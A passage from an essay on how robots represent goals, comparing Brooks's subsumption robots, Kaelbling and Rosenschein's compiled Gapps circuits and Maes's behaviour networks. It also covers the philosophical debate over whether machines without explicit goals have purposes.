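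5. The explore layer meanwhile compares the robot's progress, as measured by odometry, with its desired course. It finds that the robot has drifted south and sends a corrected heading.
6. The person walks away, the repulsive force fades, and the robot follows the corrected heading.

The explore layer detects only that the robot has not followed its heading. It receives no message that there is a person in the room. Allen makes a detour, though no layer has planned one.

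Allen can respond much sooner than Shakey because it needs only an echo, whereas Shakey had to add an unexpected box to its model first. But Shakey's method could find a way through a different room, which a sum of forces cannot do. If the person stands still exactly on Allen's line of travel, the repulsion and the desired heading cancel at one metre in this example, leaving the robot with no direction. Noisy readings or a new choice of heading might free a real robot, but the calculation doesn't guarantee it.

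Brooks wrote that Allen's top layer "would select a goal to head toward". It is debatable whether a stored heading counts as an explicit goal, but the two lower layers clearly have neither.

### Herbert, as planned and as built

Herbert was the robot that collected drink cans. Brooks planned it in 1987 with about fourteen layers, and that November Flynn and Brooks still described can collection as a future task. Connell then wrote the programs that ran on the robot and described them in *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*. He counted more than 40 behaviours, but this is not directly comparable with Brooks's fourteen layers because a layer can contain several behaviours.

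Connell also gave Herbert less internal communication than Allen had. Each of Herbert's modules took input from sensors and sent output to an arbitration network, which resolved conflicts by a fixed order of priority. No behaviour-producing module sent messages to another. This suited Herbert's slow processors, whose serial links could each carry at most ten small packets a second.

The modules could still work in sequence, because each one changed the robot's situation in a way that the sensors of the next could register. Brooks describes how this worked when Herbert picked up a can:

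| State of the world | What registers it | What the robot does next |
|---|---|---|
| Something shaped like a can is in view | A laser rangefinder that covers 60 degrees, up to about 12 feet away | Drives until its arm is lined up with the can |
| The robot's body has stopped moving | Shaft encoders on the wheels | Moves its arm to search for the can |
| The can is close to the hand | Sensors on the hand | Moves the hand until there is a finger on each side |
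| The can is between the fingers | An infrared beam from one finger to the other | Closes the hand |

The arm retracts once the hand has grasped something. According to Connell's abstract, the robot then uses a compass and its proximity sensors to bring the can home. The can finder never sends the arm a signal that there is a can to pick up. The arm starts because the wheels have stopped, and the hand closes because something has interrupted the beam.

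A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and the hand would close on it and the arm would retract, even though the robot had not searched for that can or driven up to it. Brooks thought this opportunism was an advantage of having no internal expectation of what should happen next. A BDI agent could exploit the same event only if its library contained a plan for being given a can.

Herbert's method also handles a can that disappears. If someone removes the can after the robot has stopped in front of it, the arm still begins its search because the wheels are stationary, but nothing interrupts the beam, so the hand stays open. The BDI robot described earlier closed its gripper on empty air because `grasp(can7)` was the next step in its plan. A programmer could prevent this by adding a sensor check to the plan. Herbert doesn't need an added check, because the interruption of the beam is what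 triggers its grasp.

The drawback is that different situations can produce the same sensor reading. The robot's wheels may be stationary because it has lined up with a can or because someone is standing in its way, and the shaft encoders give the same reading in both cases. The designer has to make sure that another sensor can tell the situations apart, or that a mistaken movement of the arm does no harm.

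Brooks reports that Herbert wandered around office areas, went into people's offices and took empty cans from their desks. In *New Approaches to Robotics* he adds that the arm, controlled by 17 finite state machines, could reliably find and pick up a can when the robot was parked in front of it. The can could be on the floor or on a table, with clutter in front of it. Herbert is good evidence that a robot can carry out several purposive steps in sequence without storing a goal or a record of its current step. The accounts give much less evidence of how dependably it completed the whole job, because neither includes a success rate, an analysis of failures or the number of complete trips from a desk to the collection point.

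The lack of memory is the more fundamental limit. In his abstract, Connell says he examined both the benefits and the limitations of "stateless" computation, in which a module responds only to its current sensor readings. A fully stateless robot that finds no cans in an office cannot remember this, so it may search the same office again ten minutes later.

Such a robot also could not follow a spoken request to stay out of one office until a meeting is over. The sound is gone within seconds, and unless the robot stores the request, it has nothing left to respond to. Someone could shut the office door, and the proximity sensors would keep the robot out, but a person would have to remember to open the door again after the meeting.

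### Walking and chasing

Genghis, a one-kilogram, six-legged robot, used the same approach to walk. Its network of 57 finite state machines had no plan for the path of the body and no central record of the position of the robot or any of its legs. The first layer made the robot stand, and the second made it walk without using any sensors. Further layers used force measurements to adapt the legs to rough ground and lift them over obstacles, and an inclinometer to switch off some of this adaptation when appropriate. Whiskers gave earlier warning of obstacles. Infrared sensors let the robot walk only when a person was present, and follow that person by changing how far the legs on each side swung back. Brooks believed that Genghis coped well with rough ground because its control was so distributed, but he did not compare it with a centrally controlled robot that had the same body.

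Tom and Jerry, two identical toy cars, show how an implicit goal arises. Each had four infrared sensors with yes-or-no outputs, and its entire control program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. One layer drew the car towards moving objects, and a lower layer stopped it when something was too close ahead. Together, the two layers made the car chase things while staying a little way behind them.

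Neither layer was responsible for following at a distance. The builders had tuned the front sensor to fire at a certain range, and the gap depended partly on that range. No other part of the car could read or change the range, so making the car follow more closely would require retuning the sensor.

### Why leave the goal out?

Brooks's best-known argument is that "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that senses the right things often enough does not need a stored copy. Speed was a large part of the attraction. Brooks wrote that one pass through the sense-model-plan-act cycle could often take one to five minutes, or longer. The clock in one of his robots ticked 1,500 times a minute.

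Brooks required a robot to be situated and embodied. A situated system responds directly to its current surroundings, and an embodied one has a body through which its actions affect what it senses. An airline reservation system is situated, because its responses change with its database, but it has no body. An industrial robot that sprays paint has a body but is not situated, because it repeats the same movements whatever the shape of the object in front of it.

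This argument counts against stored goals only indirectly. A robot without a world model cannot have a goal like Shakey's formula, but it can have one like a thermostat's set temperature, which needs no model of the room beyond a temperature reading. The argument is weakest for things the robot cannot sense, such as milk in a shop.

Brooks also argues that a robot does not have to represent what each of its layers is for. The designer of an explore layer can leave out obstacle avoidance because she knows the avoid layer will handle it, but this knowledge does not have to appear anywhere in the robot. The layers therefore have their purposes only implicitly. If a layer fails, the robot cannot use that layer's purpose to find a substitute, as Georgeff's traveller could after she missed her train.

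Brooks also did without the kind of central control that a BDI interpreter provides. In a subsumption robot, conflicts arise on particular wires, and suppression, inhibition and fixed priorities settle them there. No process compares the robot's goals and picks one. The designer makes much of that choice in advance by deciding which layers can override which, and the robot cannot revise that order when circumstances change unless the designer has provided for it. A group at Hughes replaced fixed priorities with a form of voting, so that a robot could take account of several behaviours at once.

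Brooks argued that a robot can behave coherently even if no part of it is in charge, because coherence can come from the way its parts interact with the world. He also argued that an observer may see a single purpose where the mechanism has none. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, he admits that it is sometimes hard to identify one event or place in the system as the reason for an action.

One program followed moving objects by switching between two visual routines. The first tracked a patch in the image but often lost it. The second detected motion but produced many false signals, especially when the robot itself was moving. Together they let the robot follow a black rubbish bin on a string, a pink plastic flamingo or a grey notebook on a grey carpet. Brooks says that the program had no notion of an identifiable object, although to an observer the robot appeared to follow one. The closest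 thing the program had to a goal was a fixed position in the image where it was designed to keep the patch.

The example shows that an observer can easily credit a robot with too much, but it doesn't show that the robot can do without something inside it that works like a goal. Keeping a patch at a fixed position is a form of error correction, and if another part of the program could have changed that position, the position would have been much like a thermostat's setting. Brooks's robots are stronger evidence against Shakey's kind of goal than against all explicit goals.

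Brooks also argued from evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, but people have had writing for less than 5,000 years. He concluded that moving and sensing in a changing world are the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning and language are fairly simple once these are in place. He considered the opposite reading, that progress was quick after symbols appeared because symbols are what matters. He replied that robots based on symbols performed worse than his own, and that symbols are of little use unless they fit the robot's sensors and actuators.

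The time evolution took to produce an ability is a doubtful measure of how hard that ability is to engineer. Even if Brooks was right to use this measure, his argument mainly supports building the sensing and moving parts first. Explicit goals could have evolved late and still be necessary for some things people do.

### What Brooks did and did not reject

Critics took Brooks to be saying that a robot should contain no representations. He corrected this in *Intelligence Without Reason*, where he accepts that a robot may have partial models of the world but still rejects explicit goals. Among his own robots, Allen used repulsive forces that Brooks describes as an internal representation, and the later Toto built a map spread across its network.

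The second half is harder to interpret. *New Approaches to Robotics*, also from 1991, says in its abstract that recent robots had demonstrated the use of plans and goals without symbolic representations, or central representations that a program can manipulate in the abstract. By that wording, Brooks objected to a particular form of goal, such as Shakey's formula. A number on a wire could be an explicit goal without taking that form.

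In *From earwigs to humans*, Brooks (1997) still listed beliefs, desires and intentions among the representations that researchers should give up. Rao and Georgeff had conceded that explicit data structures for them were not strictly necessary, so the disagreement was about whether they were worth having. Brooks thought that his robots were easy enough to understand without them. He reported little trouble with debugging, since anyone could see at a glance how a robot was interacting with the world. Watching a robot shows what it is doing, but someone who wants to know how it will respond to a change, such as a closed door, may have to test it.

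### How far the robots had got

In 1987 Brooks acknowledged that his group had run at most three layers on a physical robot and six in simulation, and had not yet integrated learning. By 1991 he could report that Genghis had learned to coordinate the lifting of its legs, using negative feedback from falling down.

It remained unclear whether the approach would scale. In 1990, Brooks listed several unsolved problems, including how to make more than about a dozen behaviour-producing modules work together productively and how to automate the design of the connections between them. Herbert already had more than 40 behaviours, but they did not communicate with one another, which avoided part of the problem. Brooks also admitted that useful behaviour was not guaranteed to emerge from a given set of modules. The designer had to rely on experience, much as the writer of a planning program relies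 on rules of thumb to keep the search short.

Audiences often told Brooks that his approach could never be extended to some harder task. He replied that nobody dismisses a medical expert system because it cannot climb mountains, and that it is equally unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it does not play chess. This is a reasonable defence of Allen or Herbert as research, but a less effective one of Brooks's larger claim that his group had in principle found the foundation of intelligence. He recognised the tension and asked for the same freedom to work step by step that researchers on symbolic systems had enjoyed.

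Brooks also conceded that, twenty years after Shakey, no mobile robot had matched all aspects of its performance in a more general environment, such as an office. Shakey could accept a new goal as a typed sentence. Allen and Herbert had no equivalent ability, though Toto could take a destination from a small panel of push buttons.

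## Goals compiled into circuits or spread across a network

In the late 1980s several researchers tried to build robots that reacted as quickly as Allen but still let designers, and sometimes users, state goals for them. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling worked on this at SRI, where an earlier team had built Shakey. Pattie Maes and Maja Matarić used other methods at MIT. None of them relied on a central planner like Shakey's.

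Their systems separate three properties that a BDI agent combines: states that stand for outcomes, a single interpreter that selects what the agent does next, and goals that can change while it runs. Herbert has none of these, but a robot can have one or two without the rest.

### Information and goals without symbols

Brooks was summarizing Rosenschein and Kaelbling's work when he remarked that an observer can legitimately talk about a robot's beliefs and goals. Their theory of situated automata gives such talk a definite meaning without requiring any symbols in the machine. In *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, they write K(x, p) to mean that a part x of the robot carries the information that p. This holds if p is true in every possible state of the world in which x has its present value.

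Suppose a wire in a robot's hand has the value 1 only when a can is between the fingers. The 1 then carries the information that the robot is holding a can, though nothing in the wire resembles a sentence. If a pencil could also produce a 1, the 1 would carry only the information that the robot is holding a can or a pencil.

Kaelbling and Rosenschein define goals in terms of information:

G(x, p) ≡ K(x, p → N)

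The robot has a fixed top-level goal called Nirvana. A part x of the robot has the goal p if x carries the information that p implies Nirvana. Subgoals follow from this definition. If x has the goal q and carries the information that p implies q, then x also carries the information that p implies Nirvana, so x has the goal p as well.

They illustrate commitment with a hungry agent that has a sandwich in the right drawer and an apple in the left. If part of its circuit passes on information about the sandwich but loses information about the apple, a designer can describe that part as having forgotten a way to find food, or as having committed itself to opening the right drawer. This commitment consists only of lost information, unlike Bratman's commitments, which resist reconsideration.

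The definition of a goal is very permissive. Kaelbling and Rosenschein note that an impossible condition always counts as a goal because it implies everything, and they set such cases aside as trivial. But if the arrow has its usual logical meaning, a condition also counts as a goal whenever x carries the information that it is false. These cases are harder to set aside, since most goals are false until the agent achieves them. The definition also does not require x to help cause the behaviour, although an explicit goal must do so.

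Their treatment of the designer's own goals is more useful here. They distinguish static goals, which the designer fixes in advance, from dynamic goals, which change as the agent runs. A static goal is "nothing more than a specification", and attributing it to the agent mainly helps the designer think. Dynamic goals can make the agent's behaviour much simpler to describe. Even so, the designer can always describe the same behaviour without them:

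f(i) = f′(extract(i, g₀), i)

Here i is the agent's current information and g₀ is its static goals. On the right, one module extracts the current goal and another chooses an action from that goal and the information. Since g₀ never changes, the action depends only on i, so some function f on the left gives the same action without computing a goal. Two machines can therefore behave identically in every situation even though only one contains a goal.

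### A goal that disappears during compilation

Kaelbling (1988), in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications*, described Gapps, a language in which a designer writes goals that the finished robot does not contain. The goal `do` means performing an action at once, `ach` means bringing a condition about, and `maint` means keeping a condition true. The designer also writes rules that reduce one goal to others. For a much simplified can-collecting robot, the rules might look like this:

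```
(defgoalr (ach can-in-bin)
  (if holding-can
      (if at-bin
          (do arm open)
          (and (maint holding-can) (ach at-bin)))
      (ach holding-can)))
(defgoalr (maint holding-can) (do arm closed))
(defgoalr (ach at-bin)        (do wheels towards-bin))
(defgoalr (ach holding-can)
  (if can-in-reach
      (do arm closed)
      (do wheels towards-can)))
```

The conditions are tests on sensor data, and `towards-bin` and `towards-can` stand for circuits that compute wheel speeds. Suppose that the sensors ignore cans already in the bin. Given the top-level goal `(ach can-in-bin)`, the compiler works as follows:

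1. It finds the rule that begins with this goal and replaces the goal with the rest of the rule.
2. At each `if`, it compiles both branches. It attaches the condition to every action in the first branch and the opposite condition to every action in the second.
3. At `and`, it merges the actions for the two goals where they are compatible. Keeping the hand closed concerns only the arm and driving to the bin concerns only the wheels, so the robot can do both.
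4. It treats the remaining goals in the same way until only conditions and actions are left.

The result is four condition-action rules:

| Condition | Arm | Wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a can, at the bin | Open | Any |
| Holding a can, not at the bin | Closed | Towards the bin |
| Not holding a can, can in reach | Closed | Any |
| Not holding a can, no can in reach | Any | Towards a can |

The compiler replaces each "any" with an arbitrary value, so a careful designer would add commands to stop the wheels while the hand moves and to open the hand on the way to a can. It then turns the rules into a circuit that tests the conditions in a fixed order and carries out the action for the first condition that is true. Each cycle takes the same short time.

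The compiler used the expression `can-in-bin` to find the first rule, but nothing in the circuit represents a can in the bin. If the robot drops the can on the way, the condition for holding one becomes false, and on the next cycle the robot reaches for the can or drives towards it. The BDI version needed a failure event and the plan `retry` to do the same. But a designer who wanted the cans on a shelf instead would have to write new rules and compile again.

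Kaelbling remarked that what Georgeff and Lansky called reactive planning was really interpreting user-written plans at run time. The same is true of the BDI can library. Its plans and these Gapps rules contain much the same advice from the designer, and the main difference is whether a program processes it before the robot starts or while it is running.

Gapps can also compile priorities. In one example, a robot must avoid crashing, get a block into another room, and avoid bothering people, in that order of importance. It normally pushes the block. If the block is in a corner, the robot cannot get into position without hitting a wall, so it asks a person to move the block, then goes back to pushing once the block is clear. The compiler settled the order of the goals beforehand and the robot only tests conditions, though an observer might say that it had weighed its goals.

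Kaelbling reports a proof that every action in a compiled program leads to the goal, but for an `ach` goal, "leads to" means only that the action is consistent with the goal eventually being true. Kaelbling and Rosenschein compiled the goal of having block a on block b, and b on c, before time 2. If b is already on c and nothing is on a or b, one of the five resulting rules puts a on b. At time 0, another allows the robot to put a on the table instead, because there would still be time to move a onto b. They considered this looseness useful for combining the program with other goals, but it means the proof does not guarantee progress.

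Kaelbling found Gapps very useful for writing navigation programs for SRI's mobile robot, although her paper gives no measurements of the robot's performance. According to Brooks, the robot Flakey used Rosenschein and Kaelbling's programs in ordinary offices near the rooms once prepared for Shakey. He thought the computation required for compilation might limit the method as programs grew, and that its guarantees depended on accurate models of the sensors and actuators.

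### Taking orders while the robot runs

A robot with compiled goals can still accept requests. Kaelbling gives it the fixed goal of following orders, along with rules that test what kind of order it has received. The robot takes one set of actions when told to move and another when told to stop. The designer has to anticipate each kind of order, but the destination in a command to move can vary.

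The can-collecting robot could follow a request to stay out of an office during a meeting if its designer had provided for such requests. The part of the circuit that handles perception would have to store which room to avoid until the meeting was over. This stored value would be an explicit goal, because other parts of the circuit would read it and act on it, and a later message could change it. The fixed goal of following orders would still have no state of its own in the circuit.

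Kaelbling and Rosenschein also describe an interpreter that applies the reduction rules while the robot runs. It can test each condition immediately instead of compiling both branches, and it can use rules that the robot learns later. In this version, the goal expressions remain in the machine. If rules can call themselves, the designer has to limit how many the interpreter applies before the robot acts, or the robot may respond too late.

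Planning fits into Gapps as a slow form of perception. A planner runs alongside the circuit and may output "no answer" for many cycles. In one example, a robot that has to reach a room stays still until it has a plan, but if time is running out, it drives toward the room.

### Maes's behaviour networks

In *How to Do the Right Thing*, Maes (1989) described an agent that keeps its goals at run time but uses no planner. The agent is a collection of competence modules, each able to do one thing. Each module has the three lists that STRIPS kept for every action: its conditions, the facts it should make true (the add list) and the facts it should make false (the delete list). These lists determine which modules are connected in the behaviour network.

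For example, the module for picking up a board requires an empty hand and a board within reach. It adds the fact that the board is in the hand and deletes both original conditions. The module for sanding the board requires the board to be in the hand, so the two modules are linked. Each goal has a strength that can change over time. *Adaptive Action Selection* (Maes, 1991) describes a robot with a goal of strength 40 to sand a board and one of strength 90 to spray-paint itself.

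Every module has a number, its activation level, that rises and falls in the following ways:

- Each condition that the agent observes raises the modules that need it.
- Each goal raises the modules that could achieve it, in proportion to the goal's strength.
- Each goal that the agent has achieved and should preserve lowers the modules that would undo it.
- A module that can run raises the modules whose conditions it would make true.
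- A module that cannot yet run raises the modules that could supply its missing conditions.
- Every module lowers the modules that would undo any of its conditions that currently hold.

After each round, a decay function keeps the overall activation within bounds. The agent then runs the module with the highest activation among those that can run and have passed a threshold. If none qualifies, activation continues to spread. Once a module has run, its activation returns to zero.

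A small invented example shows how such a network can look ahead. A robot sees a can and a charger. Its goals are to hold a can, with strength 10, and to charge its battery, with strength 3. The module `approach` needs a can in view and brings it within reach, `grasp` needs a can within reach and puts it in the hand, and `recharge` needs a charger in view and charges the battery. No module undoes another's conditions, so there is no inhibition.

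In this example, each observed condition adds 4 and each goal adds its strength. Because `grasp` cannot run yet, it sends half its previous level back to `approach`, and `approach` sends a fifth of its own level forward to `grasp`. If the three levels add up to more than 30, decay scales them down to a total of 30.

| Round | `approach` | `grasp` | `recharge` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
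| 2 | 8.2 | 13.1 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

In the second round, for instance, `approach` has 4 from the first round, gains 4 because the can is visible, and receives 5 from `grasp`. Decay then reduces the total from 13 to 8.2. `Grasp` has the highest level throughout but cannot run because the can is out of reach.

With a threshold of 6, the robot recharges after the first round. With a threshold of 9, it waits until the third round. By then the stronger goal has raised `approach` above `recharge`, so the robot drives to the can. Once the can is within reach, `grasp` can run, and its level is 17.5 after the fourth round. The robot has carried out two steps in the right order without storing a sequence.

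A higher threshold therefore gives the network more foresight but makes it slower to choose. Four other parameters also affect its choices. Goal-orientedness controls how much activation comes from goals and flows backwards. If the designer halves it in the example and leaves the threshold at 9, `recharge` reaches 10.6 in the second round and the robot takes the nearer opportunity. Data-orientedness controls how much activation comes from observed conditions and flows forwards. A third parameter sets the strength of inhibition. If it is larger than goal-orientedness, avoiding conflicts between goals matters more than achieving them. The last parameter sets the average level to which decay reduces activation, and therefore how much past rounds influence the next choice.

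Like a BDI agent, a behaviour network tends to continue what it is doing, but only because activation remains from earlier rounds. A designer can strengthen this tendency for a robot with unreliable sensors or weaken it where the surroundings change quickly. Maes found that setting the parameters by hand was sometimes very difficult, so she added a second network of the same kind, whose modules monitor the first and change its parameters.

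Maes reported that her networks could plan and anticipate in several example applications, but other researchers found serious weaknesses. Tyrrell (1994) tested her mechanism in a detailed simulation of the choices a wild animal faces. It did not perform well, and he traced the problem to central features of the design.

In *Pronomes in Behavior Nets*, Rhodes (1995) identified a problem with tasks that involve many objects. The modules have no variables, so a robot with 50 tools may need 50 modules for reaching them and another 50 for grasping them. Rhodes added a slot that holds the tool currently wanted, so one grasping module could work for every tool. A BDI plan gets the same benefit from a variable such as C in binned(C).

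Rhodes's extended network still handled failure badly when a goal took five or ten steps to reach. It would sometimes repeat a failed action forever, and if he reduced its inertia, it often switched back and forth between two solutions. He attributed this to the network keeping no record of which modules had run and whether they had succeeded. The BDI interpreter's failure events supply part of that record.

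### Toto's map of behaviours

The rival groups borrowed from one another. *The Behavior Language; User's Guide* (Brooks, 1990) describes a robot language with ways of spreading activation based partly on Maes's work. Matarić, also in Brooks's group, used a related idea in Toto, a robot that had to find its way back to places it had visited.

Toto had a ring of sonar sensors and a compass. It followed walls, and when its readings stayed consistent for long enough, it registered a landmark such as a wall on its left or a corridor. It assigned each new landmark to an unused behaviour, which stored the landmark's type, compass direction and approximate length. Links connected this behaviour to those for neighbouring landmarks. When Toto later detected a landmark that matched a stored one, the corresponding behaviour became active, representing the robot's location.

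A user could choose a known landmark as the destination. The behaviour for that landmark sent a message to its neighbours, which passed it on, each adding the length of its own landmark. Several copies of the message might reach the behaviour for the robot's current position by different routes. The robot set off in the direction the copy with the lowest total had come from, so it would choose a 12-metre route over a 20-metre one. It chose again at the next landmark, so no part of the network had to store the whole route.

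Matarić tested Toto in office surroundings. She reported that it built its map as it moved and reached chosen landmarks by the shortest route it knew. When it found the way blocked, it changed the map and looked for another route, which Shakey had needed a planner to do.

While Toto travels to a landmark, the state of the behaviour for that landmark is an explicit goal. It represents being at a particular place, it influences the other behaviours through its messages, and the user can change it by choosing another landmark. However, Toto can be sent only to landmarks already in its map, and it cannot represent other kinds of outcome, such as a can being in a bin.

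Toto therefore combines an explicit goal with distributed control. A Gapps circuit with a fixed goal is the opposite, with no explicit goal and a single ordered list of conditions that sets all its outputs. Maes's networks fall between central and distributed control, since activation spreads locally but the agent compares all eligible modules before it acts. Whether a goal is explicit is more closely tied to whether it can change at run time than to whether control is distributed. To pursue different outcomes after different orders in otherwise identical situations, a robot needs some internal state that differs with the order.

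| System | Explicit goal in the running machine | Control | Goal changeable at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDI agent | Yes, if its plans tie the goal to an outcome | Central interpreter | Yes |
| Herbert | No | Distributed | No |
| Gapps circuit with a fixed goal | No | Central list of conditions | No |
| Gapps circuit that follows orders | Yes, the stored order | Central list of conditions | Yes, for kinds of order the designer anticipated |
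| Maes's behaviour network | Yes, each with a strength | Distributed, with a final comparison of modules | Yes |
| Toto | Yes, the state of the destination's behaviour | Distributed | Yes, among known landmarks |

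## Whether a machine with no explicit goal has a goal

Herbert took drink cans from desks, although none of its internal states represented a can in its proper place. Someone watching would have said that the robot was trying to collect cans, and could have used that description to guess where it would go next. Whether the description is true of Herbert depends on what a purpose is. It could be a pattern in a machine's behaviour, or it could lie in the internal states that produce that behaviour.

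Kaelbling and Rosenschein's two circuits act identically, although only one computes a goal. The other has the same goal if purpose lies in the pattern of its behavior, but no goal if purpose lies in its inner states.

### The intentional stance and the realist reply

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of the view that purpose lies in the pattern of behaviour. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer would work out Herbert's next move from voltages and friction. From the design stance, she would assume that each module works as its builder intended and predict the move from the wiring. From the intentional stance, she would treat Herbert as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given what it can sense and what it ought to want given what it is for, and predict that it will do whatever serves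 those wants. According to Dennett, if this last strategy predicts an object's behaviour reliably and in detail, the object really has beliefs and desires, and there is nothing further to discover about whether it has them.

Dennett argued that a goal is a real pattern in behavior, not a convenient fiction. He imagined Martians who can calculate the path of every particle but have no notion of a goal. They could predict each of Herbert's movements, but they would miss the fact that the robot would also have ended up holding the can if it had stood on another desk or if someone had pushed a chair into the way. These cases have little in common physically except how they end.

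The stance can also fail, so saying that something has a goal is not trivial. Saying that a stone wants to reach the ground adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity. The stance works only partly for Herbert. The robot might start searching with its arm merely because a person had blocked its wheels, which an agent that wanted cans would not do. Dennett could accept this, since he thought that having goals was a matter of degree and put the thermostat near the bottom of the scale.

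Realists such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are inner states that stand for things and cause behaviour. On this view, successfully predicting a machine's behaviour by assigning it a goal is only evidence that it has one. The best argument for this view comes from machines that behave alike but differ inside. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up its next line. It would talk like an intelligent person, yet Block argued that all the intelligence would belong to its programmers. A defender of Dennett can answer that no such table would fit in the universe, and that any machine of realistic size must have some structure that produces its behaviour. But, as in Herbert's case, this structure need not include a state that stands for the outcome.

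Realists also have to explain what makes an inner state stand for something. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, summarises an answer that Fodor, Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan helped to develop, that a state represents something because of its function. A state in a frog's brain represents a fly if its function is to help the frog survive by catching flies. As Müller notes, it is hard to say which causes of such a state are the correct ones. The frog will snap at any small dark thing that moves, so it is unclear why the state stands for a fly in particular. The same problem arises with the infrared beam between Herbert's fingers, which either a can or a pencil will interrupt.

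A realist can appeal to function to grant Herbert a purpose without finding a goal inside it. A heart is for pumping blood, though nothing in the heart represents blood being pumped. Similarly, Herbert's modules are there because they make it collect cans, and in that sense collecting cans is Herbert's implicit goal.

Brooks leaned towards treating a goal as a pattern in behaviour. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) includes the principle that complex behaviour may simply reflect a complex environment, and that the complexity may be something an observer ascribes to the organism. Brooks later wrote that representations appear "only in the eye or mind of the observer". Rapaport's course notes, *Brooks* (2003), equate this remark with Dennett's intentional stance. The two positions are close, but Dennett's pattern exists whether or not anyone observes it, whereas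 Brooks's "only" suggests that it needs an observer.

Brooks described goal-directed behaviour as emerging from simpler parts that were not goal-directed. Müller replies that the builders kept adjusting the machines until they behaved as desired. If so, an observer who says that Herbert is looking for cans is identifying what its builders selected for, not just reading a purpose into it.

### What counts as a representation

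Much of the dispute about what Brooks's robots contain was over the meaning of "representation". Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, distinguished two senses of the word. In the weaker sense, a state represents whatever it reliably varies with. Brooks's robots have many wires whose messages vary with earlier signals and often with things in the world, such as a real edge or a movement of the hand. Kirsh wrote that if covariation is enough, then Brooks accepts the need for representations too.

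In the stronger sense, a representation is a symbol that the agent can combine with others, so that the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement. An agent with the concept of red can apply it to an apple, to paint, or to an object it has never seen. Brooks's wires do not allow this. Kirsh took combinable symbols to be the real target of Brooks's rhetoric, but complained that much of it also applied to simpler representations. For example, a vision system may compute edges and depths explicitly for use at one stage of processing, without being able to think about them.

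Neither sense quite fits a goal. A BDI agent has the goal `binned(can7)` before the can is in the bin, so the goal cannot represent that outcome by varying with it. The goal is connected to the outcome through what it makes the agent do. And a thermostat's setting counts as an explicit goal even though the thermostat cannot combine it with anything.

Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, used the vocabulary of symbols much more freely. They were defending symbolic models of the mind against researchers who, by their account, considered planning and representation irrelevant to everyday human activity. They called even Brooks's robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems". This requires counting an eight-bit number on a wire as a symbol. There is some case for this, since the number may stand for a heading and the machine at the other end treats it as one.

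Clancey, who quoted the phrase to reject it, objected that Vera and Simon used "symbol" for things as different as a word in a computer program, a process in the brain, and a person's experience of picturing something. He added that people can model anything symbolically, so a symbolic model of Allen doesn't establish that Allen contains symbols.

Philip Agre had a stake in this argument because he and David Chapman had written Pengi, a program that plays a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi's descriptions of the game fall between Kirsh's two senses. The lecture notes *Situated Activity* explain the idea by contrasting two ways to describe a block. One gives the block a name and coordinates, as in `(at block-213 427 991)`. The other, `the-block-I'm-pushing`, identifies the block by its role in what the agent is doing. It needs no variable, and it refers to a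 different block as soon as the agent pushes a different one.

Agre replied to Vera and Simon the same year in *The Symbolic Worldview* (Agre, 1993). The word "worldview" fits their treatment of Brooks. A hypothesis about what is inside intelligent machines should exclude some machines, but if Shakey's formulas, Pengi's descriptions and the numbers on Allen's wires are all symbols, calling Allen a symbol system doesn't distinguish it from Shakey.

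Müller also treats the two kinds of machine alike, but for the opposite reason, since he thinks neither contains representations. His argument begins with a rock that hangs from a tree, next to a sign explaining that if the rock is wet it is raining, and if it swings it is windy. The rock carries information about the weather, but it represents the weather only for people who use it that way. Müller says much the same of the metal strip that bends with the temperature in a thermostat, and of the symbols in a conventional AI program. A string of bits that the programmers regard as a location helps them write the program, but means nothing to the program.

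If that is correct, robotics had no representations for Brooks to remove. Müller concludes that the distinctive feature of Brooks's robots is the absence of central control. The 1986 paper partly supports this reading. In it, Brooks says that a mobile robot needs no central control module, but he writes freely of layers that pursue their own goals, and his list of future layers includes one that would form and carry out plans to change the world. However, he later rejected explicit goals as well as central control.

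Müller's argument also overlooks a practical difference between Shakey and Herbert. Even if the formula about the blocked door meant nothing to Shakey, someone could send the robot to a different door by typing a different sentence. No comparable change to a single state would have made Herbert collect cups. To separate explicit goals from implicit ones, "stands for an outcome" need only mean that changing a state's value systematically changes which outcome the machine brings about. This leaves open whether the state means anything to the machine.

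### Allen's destination

Allen's explore layer is harder to classify than Herbert. In the version Brooks described in 1986, a module called Pathplan receives an angle to turn and a distance to travel, which he calls a goal specification. A module called Integrate adds up the robot's actual movements since it chose the destination. Pathplan compares the two, sends corrected headings to the layer below, and stops when the robot seems close enough. In the laboratory, the robot usually chose the most distant point in the room. It swerved when people walked in front of it but still reached that point, even when it had to squeeze between obstacles.

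The angle and distance can reasonably be called an explicit goal. Together they specify a place the robot has not yet reached. Another module supplies them and can replace them. They also help cause the robot's behaviour, because Pathplan's headings suppress the random wandering.

One of Brooks's simulations comes close to testing this directly. He replaced the module that looks for free corridors with one that simply output two precise corridor descriptions. The simulated robot followed the first and then the second, avoided a square obstacle on the way, and went back to wandering. It did not reach either destination exactly, because the simulator added errors of up to five per cent to every turn and forward movement. The lower layers were unchanged, so supplying different corridor descriptions was enough to redirect the robot.

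One objection is that the numbers describe a movement, not a place. Suppose someone lifts Allen halfway through a trip and puts it down three metres to the left, facing the same way. Its wheels have not turned, so Integrate registers no movement. Pathplan will then stop the robot three metres from the original target, and nothing in the machine will register a failure. The numbers may therefore have stood only for a certain amount of turning and rolling, which the robot completed.

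The mistake does not settle whether the numbers represent a place or a movement, though. A blindfolded person carried across a room would make it too, and she would certainly have had a destination in mind. As Müller points out, misrepresentation is also representation. The way the robot uses the numbers favours the place. They come from a scan of the room, and Pathplan keeps changing the robot's movements so that it ends up at the location they specify. If they stood for a fixed series of movements, every detour round a person would count as an error.

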